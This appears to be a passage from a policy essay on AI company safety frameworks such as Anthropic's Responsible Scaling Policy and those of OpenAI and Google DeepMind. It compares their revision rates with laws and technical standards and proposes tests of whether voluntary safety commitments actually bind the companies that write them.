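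California's SB 53 resembles an undated reference, because when a developer revises its framework, its legal duty changes too. Unlike the businesses that must comply with the standard in Nevada, developers under SB 53 write the framework they must follow.

### Standards for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the approach of ISO/IEC 27001 to AI. An organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, assign responsibilities and keep improving its controls, and an auditor can certify that it does so. The standard sets no capability thresholds or conditions under which a developer must stop, so it can't replace a safety framework. It has no known revisions. Under ISO's limit for first editions, the committee must decide by the end of 2028 whether to confirm, change or withdraw it.

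NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and planned a formal review, with public input, by 2028. Under NIST's numbering rule, the first number of a version changes only for a major revision, and the number after the point changes for a minor one. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's safety framework would count as a major revision under this rule and would have been numbered 4.0.

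Both NIST and the payment card council have responded to newer AI systems with separate guidance. NIST issued a companion document on generative AI in July 2024 without changing the framework. The council published a supplement on using AI in payment systems and defending against attacks that use AI (Malone, *Just Published*, 2026). Such supplements let a standards body respond quickly, but they don't count as revisions because the main text stays the same.

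Standards bodies are also open to political pressure. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI framework. Such changes can have legal consequences. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to some companies that substantially follow the most recent version of NIST's generative AI guidance, so NIST can change the conditions for that defence by revising the guidance.

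The EU adopted its AI Act before the standards meant to support it were finished. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems by 30 April 2025. Their first draft reached public comment six months after that deadline, and the EU later postponed the duties that the standards were meant to support. Once the standards are finished and the Commission cites them in the EU's *Official Journal*, companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act.

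CEN also reviews its standards after five years, according to CEN's *Review of European Standards*, but follows ISO's decision where it has adopted an ISO text. Revising one of the AI standards won't automatically change the legal position, because the presumption of conformity depends on the edition the Commission has cited.

These standards don't cover the safety duties of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Those companies can rely on the EU code of practice until a European standard for their duties exists.

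## Does frequent revision show adaptability or a lack of binding force?

This table compares the main frameworks, laws and standards by revisions per year up to 5 December 2026. "So far" marks an instrument less than three years old. A dash means there is no reliable split between major and minor revisions.

| Instrument | All revisions | Major revisions | First three years | Who approves changes | Penalty for breach |
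|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.67 | Board, after consulting the trust | None under the policy |
| xAI's framework | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 so far | xAI | Up to $1 million under SB 53 |
| Google DeepMind's framework | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 so far | Unnamed bodies within Google | Probably up to $1 million under SB 53 |
| Meta's framework | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 so far | Meta | Unclear |
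| Microsoft's framework | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 so far | Microsoft | Unclear |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 so far | Chief executive or a delegate | None under the framework |
| Amazon's framework | 0 | 0 | 0 so far | Amazon | Unclear |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 so far | Legislature and governor | $1 million, then $3 million, from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 so far | Parliament and Council | Up to 3% of turnover for developers of general-purpose models |
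| California's SB 53 | 0 | 0 | 0 so far | Legislature and governor | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU code of practice | 0 | 0 | 0 so far | Outside drafters, then assessment by the Commission | Only through the AI Act |
| US tax code | 1.0 (2001–2012) | 0.02 | At least 0.67 | Congress and president | Interest, fines, prison |
| US Clean Air Act | At least 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.67 | Congress and president | Fines, prison |
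| US Toxic Substances Control Act | At least 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 | Congress and president | Fines, prison |
| US children's privacy rule | At least 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.33 | Federal Trade Commission | Fines |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | 0 to end of 2025 | 0 | 0 | Parliament and Council | Up to 4% of turnover |
| PCI DSS | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.33 | Card companies' council | Contractual charges, loss of card payments |
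| US National Electrical Code | 0.33 since 1975 | – | 0.33 | Fire protection association | Depends on local law |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0 | NIST | None for companies |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | 0.14 | – | 0 | National standards bodies | Loss of certificate |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised their frameworks more often than OpenAI by all three measures. Anthropic's rate is about seven times OpenAI's for all revisions but less than twice OpenAI's for major ones, of which Anthropic has made two and OpenAI one. Compared with Google DeepMind, Anthropic's rate is twice as high for all revisions but half as high for major ones.

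Both companies also have higher rates than the older laws and the technical standards on all three measures. But Google DeepMind's lead over the tax code is narrow, and it disappears if each of the roughly 390 changes a year to the code is counted separately. OpenAI's rate of major revisions is well above that of any older law, but its overall revision rate is below those of the tax code and PCI DSS.

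### The case for adaptability

Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, as GovAI confirms. He defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post that gives his own views, not the company's. He had helped METR work out the idea of such policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the rewrite a month later.

Karnofsky argues that a binding promise discourages bad decisions later only if its author guessed correctly about the future. If the guess was wrong, the promise makes it harder to do the right thing, and people tend to satisfy its wording while neglecting its purpose. Companies write capability thresholds before anyone has seen a model that reaches them, so some of their guesses will be wrong.

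His example comes from inside Anthropic, whose old policy required models to resist jailbreaks. He thinks the company achieved much stronger protection against requests about biological and chemical weapons than it would have without that requirement. The work needed help from departments with other priorities, and a published goal made that help easier to get.

The requirements for the next level worked much less well because they set a goal too distant to guide anyone's next steps. Staff understood them to mean protecting model weights against state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build it in time without pausing development, possibly for years.

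He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not reached the higher thresholds, because the opposite finding could have badly damaged the company. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable judgement. But if he is right about the pressure, a threshold with severe consequences for the company can distort the assessments of whether a model has reached it, and the promise could then fail without anyone formally breaking it.

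Anthropic's record since February gives his alternative some support. Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks better than its bug bounty did, described this as a research problem, and expressed only "moderate confidence" of success. It finished almost three months early. But this is only one goal, and Anthropic both set it and judged whether it had met it.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund wrote GovAI's analysis, which also represents only their own views. They disliked version 3.0 at first but came to support it with reservations. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could have kept its pledge and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind its competitors. It could have kept the pledge but relied on an exception instead of pausing, which would have tempted it to understate the danger its own models added. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, which they consider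 the best option.

The exception had been in a footnote since 2023. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The pledge was therefore never unconditional, though few readers seem to have noticed.

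Williams and Freund still think that dropping it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise but not the new reports. They think Anthropic could have done more to offset this by committing to minimum staffing for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve releases above a certain level of capability.

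### The case that the promises don't bind

Economists call the general problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a paper on economic policy. In one of their examples, a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain announces that it won't build flood defences there. If people build anyway, protecting them becomes the sensible choice, and they build because they can foresee this. The government may have been sincere and has learned nothing new about floods, but it faces a different choice once the houses are there.

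An AI company that promises to stop at a dangerous threshold is in a similar position. It gains trust, recruits and perhaps lighter regulation when it makes the promise, but the burden of keeping it comes later. By then the company already has many of the benefits, and rewriting the promise may be its best option. Outsiders who can see this coming should give the promise less weight from the start.

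The condition under which a purely self-interested company keeps its promise is simple:

C < P + R

C is the cost of keeping the promise, P is the expected legal penalty for breaking or dropping it, and R is the value of the trust lost by doing so. Suppose that a delay would cost $200 million. California's maximum penalty for one violation is half a percent of that, and for a purely voluntary framework P is close to zero. Whether the developer keeps the promise therefore depends almost entirely on R. Leaders who care about the danger itself may accept a larger cost, but then their values constrain them and the promise adds little.

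Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. One possibility they suggested was a two-year delay before new economic rules took effect. Anthropic's policy lets the company publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a similar argument without the economics. He reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, he imagined a website that points users to its firm promise never to share their private messages. A week later, the site uses a clause that lets it change its privacy policy and sends the messages to strangers. Few users would accept that the site had only been describing its policy at the time.

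Mowshowitz (2026) collected many of the other reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI companies, wrote that companies that promise to take an expensive safety measure in the future back out when the time comes. He could recall one exception, Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold to Google, which had promised an ethics board. Yudkowsky thought Google then broke its side of the deal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued that a commitment is only useful if people can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable. He also thought Anthropic had used the policy to dismiss critics, attract staff who cared about safety and argue for voluntary promises at a time when governments were more open to regulation.

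Anthropic's employees responded in different ways. Evan Hubinger had once told a critic that the policy made the conditions for a pause very clear. After version 3.0, he maintained that he had only described where the lines were and had never claimed they wouldn't move. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that the rewrite was a U-turn and argued that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training models while competitors raced ahead. Sam Bowman admitted that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, but thought the new reporting duties still had some force.

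Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded the most. He considered version 3.0 an improvement, but wrote that many employees, including himself, had presented the early commitments as much firmer than they were. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism. He didn't accept that there had been a secret decision to treat the promises as conditional, because no version had clearly explained what a commitment meant in a document the company expected to amend.

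### What the two sides disagree about

Several of the critics think Anthropic was right to change the policy. Habryka called the old one unworkable, and Mowshowitz thought it much better to drop a promise openly in advance than to break it quietly later. They mainly object that Anthropic made the promise, benefited from it and then asked people to trust new commitments.

There is little dispute about the impression Anthropic gave either. In version 2.2, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment". Williams and Freund think that many people took it to be binding and that the company failed to correct them. Karnofsky also holds Anthropic responsible for the misunderstanding. He is less sure how much harm it did. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he had seen few specific accounts of who promised what and who relied on it. Habryka's account of his conversations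 is fairly specific, but it is one person's recollection.

The deeper disagreement is about embarrassment. Karnofsky never expected these policies to be unbreakable, but he thought a company would work hard to avoid publicly missing a standard it had set for itself. Yet he also asks readers to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a looser commitment is a bad sign. Mowshowitz replies that people's anger at broken commitments *was* the enforcement mechanism. His argument is stronger, because if outsiders stop treating a weaker promise as a failure, R in the formula above shrinks, and little else holds a company to a voluntary framework.

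Karnofsky's best response is that Anthropic can't really rewrite its policy whenever it likes, since version 3.0 took about a year of effort. That is good evidence of internal resistance to a complete rewrite. Smaller changes were evidently much easier. Anthropic made four revisions in the 134 days after version 3.0, two of which altered the threshold for automated research.

### Why a count can't settle it

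A company would be expected to revise its framework often if it were learning, but also if it were escaping its promises. Frequent revision therefore favours one explanation only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation than under the other.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that frequent revision has a probability of 0.6 if a company is adapting sensibly and 0.7 if its framework lacks binding force. Someone who starts with even odds should then put the probability of a lack of force at:

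0.7 ÷ (0.6 + 0.7) = 0.54

A high revision rate moves the odds only from 50:50 to about 54:46 in favour of a lack of binding force. A low rate is also weak evidence. On the same assumptions, its probability is 0.4 if the frameworks are adaptable and 0.3 if they lack binding force, which moves the odds to about 57:43 in favour of adaptability.

The calculation applies only once, because the 0.6 and 0.7 already describe Anthropic's whole record of eight revisions. Repeating it for each revision would wrongly raise the probability of a lack of force to 77 percent. The revisions also aren't independent, since several of the later ones adjusted clauses that version 3.0 had introduced. Both explanations can be true of the same company, which may learn a great deal from a rule and still refuse to be constrained by it.

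Whether a rule is binding depends little on how often it is revised. Congress changes the tax code every year and the card companies' council has revised PCI DSS ten times, but taxpayers and shops have to follow the current text. Amazon appears never to have revised its framework, but it could do so at any time. The tax code and PCI DSS are binding because someone other than the person who must comply controls the text, and because breaking it costs money.

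### Four better tests

Some features of a revision are much more informative than how often revisions occur. For example, a company might quietly loosen a rule days before it would have to comply. If the probability of this is 0.1 when the company is adapting sensibly and 0.4 when its framework lacks force, one such episode moves even odds to 80:20 that the framework lacks force. These numbers are also invented, but a fourfold difference is plausible for this kind of conduct and hard to imagine for a revision rate.

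Four features are worth checking: the direction of the change, its timing, the procedure and notice, and the consequences of a breach.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | More reporting, weaker promise to stop | Mostly loosening | Mostly tightening, but no explicit duty to stop |
| Timing | Several changes close to an obligation, but later declared a threshold met | Loosened early; no revision when the Critical threshold arrived | No clear case |
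| Procedure and notice | Board approval and a full changelog; no notice | Executive approval; an incomplete changelog | Unnamed approvers; a sparse changelog |
| Consequences of breach | Mainly lost trust | Mainly lost trust | Probably a penalty in California |

### Direction of change

If a company only ever finds that its rules were too strict, and never too lenient, something other than learning is probably influencing its revisions. How much each clause constrains the company matters more than how many clauses were tightened or loosened, because a company can add ten reporting duties that are easy to meet while removing the one rule that could have delayed a product.

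Anthropic partly fits that pattern. Publishing detailed Risk Reports takes work, and giving the trust a veto over external reviewers reduces management's control. But version 3.0 removed the pledge that could have forced a pause. According to GovAI, it also removed the lower of the two thresholds for automated research, and with it the duty to make an affirmative case for safety. The new version also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explanation.

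Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept all its existing protections and loosened only its promises about the future. This could reflect either adaptability or a lack of binding force, because future requirements are the ones a company understands least and it can still avoid their costs.

OpenAI did worse on this test. Most of the important changes in version 2 loosened the framework. One weakened a promise of outside audits that OpenAI had not kept, which is evidence that the beta had little force on audits.

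Google DeepMind has the best record of the three, because the higher security standard it added in version 3.1 is expensive to meet. But it only recommends that standard, and all three have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

### Timing

Loosening a rule is most suspicious just before the rule would apply. Most of the evidence here comes from Anthropic because it records its changes in detail, which also makes it easier to criticise than a company with a vaguer record.

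Anthropic's change to the insider-threat footnote in May 2025 looks bad on this test, because it narrowed the security standard about a week before the company activated it. In Karnofsky's account, some people at the company had believed that the standard required protection even against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. He considers that goal unrealistic for the time available. He thinks the company probably met the lower standard even without some of the special controls it built to limit how fast data could leave its systems. His account suggests that Anthropic could not meet the stricter reading when the deadline arrived.

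In Anthropic's favour, it launched Claude Opus 4 under the stronger protections without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that this was a precaution, which the policy allowed. A company determined to avoid the standard could have argued that the model didn't need it.

The timing of version 3.0 is more ambiguous. Anthropic abolished the lower research threshold two weeks after admitting that it was increasingly hard to rule out. However, Thomas recalls staff discussing something like the new approach as early as January 2025, more than a year before, so Claude Opus 4.6 can't have been the original reason. Karnofsky wanted to make the change well before any deadline because a last-minute retreat would encourage other companies to lower their standards. But he also openly gives the expected burden of the higher levels as a reason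 for the rewrite. Anthropic acted early to avoid an obligation it expected to find unacceptable, which is close to what Kydland and Prescott would have predicted.

In August 2026, Mowshowitz predicted that if a model technically crossed a company's threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. Consistent with this, Anthropic had reworded its research threshold a week before the date covered by its August report. In November, contrary to the prediction, Anthropic determined that the threshold had been crossed. By then, crossing it no longer required a fixed set of safeguards, so the admission committed the company to less than it would have a year earlier.

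OpenAI eased its wording for Critical cyberattacks 16 months before Astra met the threshold. The change came too early to look like an escape from a particular obligation, and it made Astra more likely to qualify. When the model came close to the threshold, OpenAI announced it and left the text unchanged. This would count strongly in OpenAI's favour if it had then followed the halt clause in full, but it continued some development that the clause appears to forbid. A company that applies its rules loosely has less need to revise them, so OpenAI's stable text is weak evidence that its framework is binding.

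Google DeepMind is not known to have revised a rule just before a model became subject to it. But the thresholds in its framework are vague enough that an outsider might not be able to tell if it had.

This test can also wrongly flag binding instruments. The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI six days before they were due to apply, and the payment card industry's standards council gave shops two more years to replace outdated encryption. The difference is that the companies covered by the Act and the shops could not grant themselves the extensions, and both extensions set a new date.

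### Procedure and notice

A company that changes its framework because it has learned something loses little by announcing the change in advance and letting people object. Advance notice is much less attractive to a company that wants to escape a duty before anyone can react.

All three developers allow themselves to change their frameworks without public comment, but their practices differ. Anthropic has the best procedure, with board approval, a public changelog and reasons for most changes, but it has not always drawn attention to what it removed. In May 2025 the journalist Garrison Lovely reported that the company had dropped its promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance (*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*). Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, but the version 2.1 entry on its policy page still mentions the new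 promise and not the one it replaced.

Drafts close to version 3.0 were widely visible to Anthropic's staff for at least three months, according to Thomas, and the board approved the final text shortly before publication. The company could have published a draft during those months. Outsiders might not have changed the decision, but people who had joined, funded or defended Anthropic because of the pledge could have responded while it was still in force.

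On this test, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all fall far short of the card companies' council. OpenAI gave more warning than Anthropic in one respect, announcing a new version two months ahead, but it didn't publish the proposed text. OpenAI's blog posts since August 2026 have bypassed even its own revision procedure. Google DeepMind didn't issue a press release for version 3.1.

### Consequences of a breach

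A company framework can affect behaviour without a legal penalty. The best evidence of this is Karnofsky's account of the jailbreak filters, in which the policy apparently led busy departments to do work they would otherwise have neglected. He is not a neutral witness, and he is unsure whether the result justified all the effort. The work was demanding, but it didn't require Anthropic to stop developing or selling its models.

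Outside scrutiny adds some pressure. On 5 November 2026, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the research threshold, five days before the company declared the threshold met. There is no evidence that one caused the other. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected the findings.

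The legal consequences are weaker for Anthropic and OpenAI because both have separate compliance frameworks. Google DeepMind appears to have only one framework, so California could probably fine it for violating the document that contains its capability thresholds. The maximum fine is tiny for a company of Google's size, and Google could avoid being fined by revising the document first. Securities law also applies when Anthropic describes its policy to investors, but it punishes misleading statements, not a decision to weaken the policy.

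It is still unclear what happens when Anthropic meets a threshold. Zinner reports that when the company announced the November determination in a filing, it was still "evaluating the implications". A rule with strong binding force would have settled the main implications beforehand.

Three weeks later Anthropic announced its release pause and training delay. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at an important sacrifice to itself. It is unclear whether a training delay of at least six weeks counts as extended, but moving more than 100 technical employees to other projects is a real sacrifice. The pause is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up speed for safety, but much weaker evidence that the policy binds them. For cases that the policy's rules on delay don't cover, Anthropic had promised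 in version 3.4 only to "strongly consider pausing", and its leaders can resume whenever they choose.
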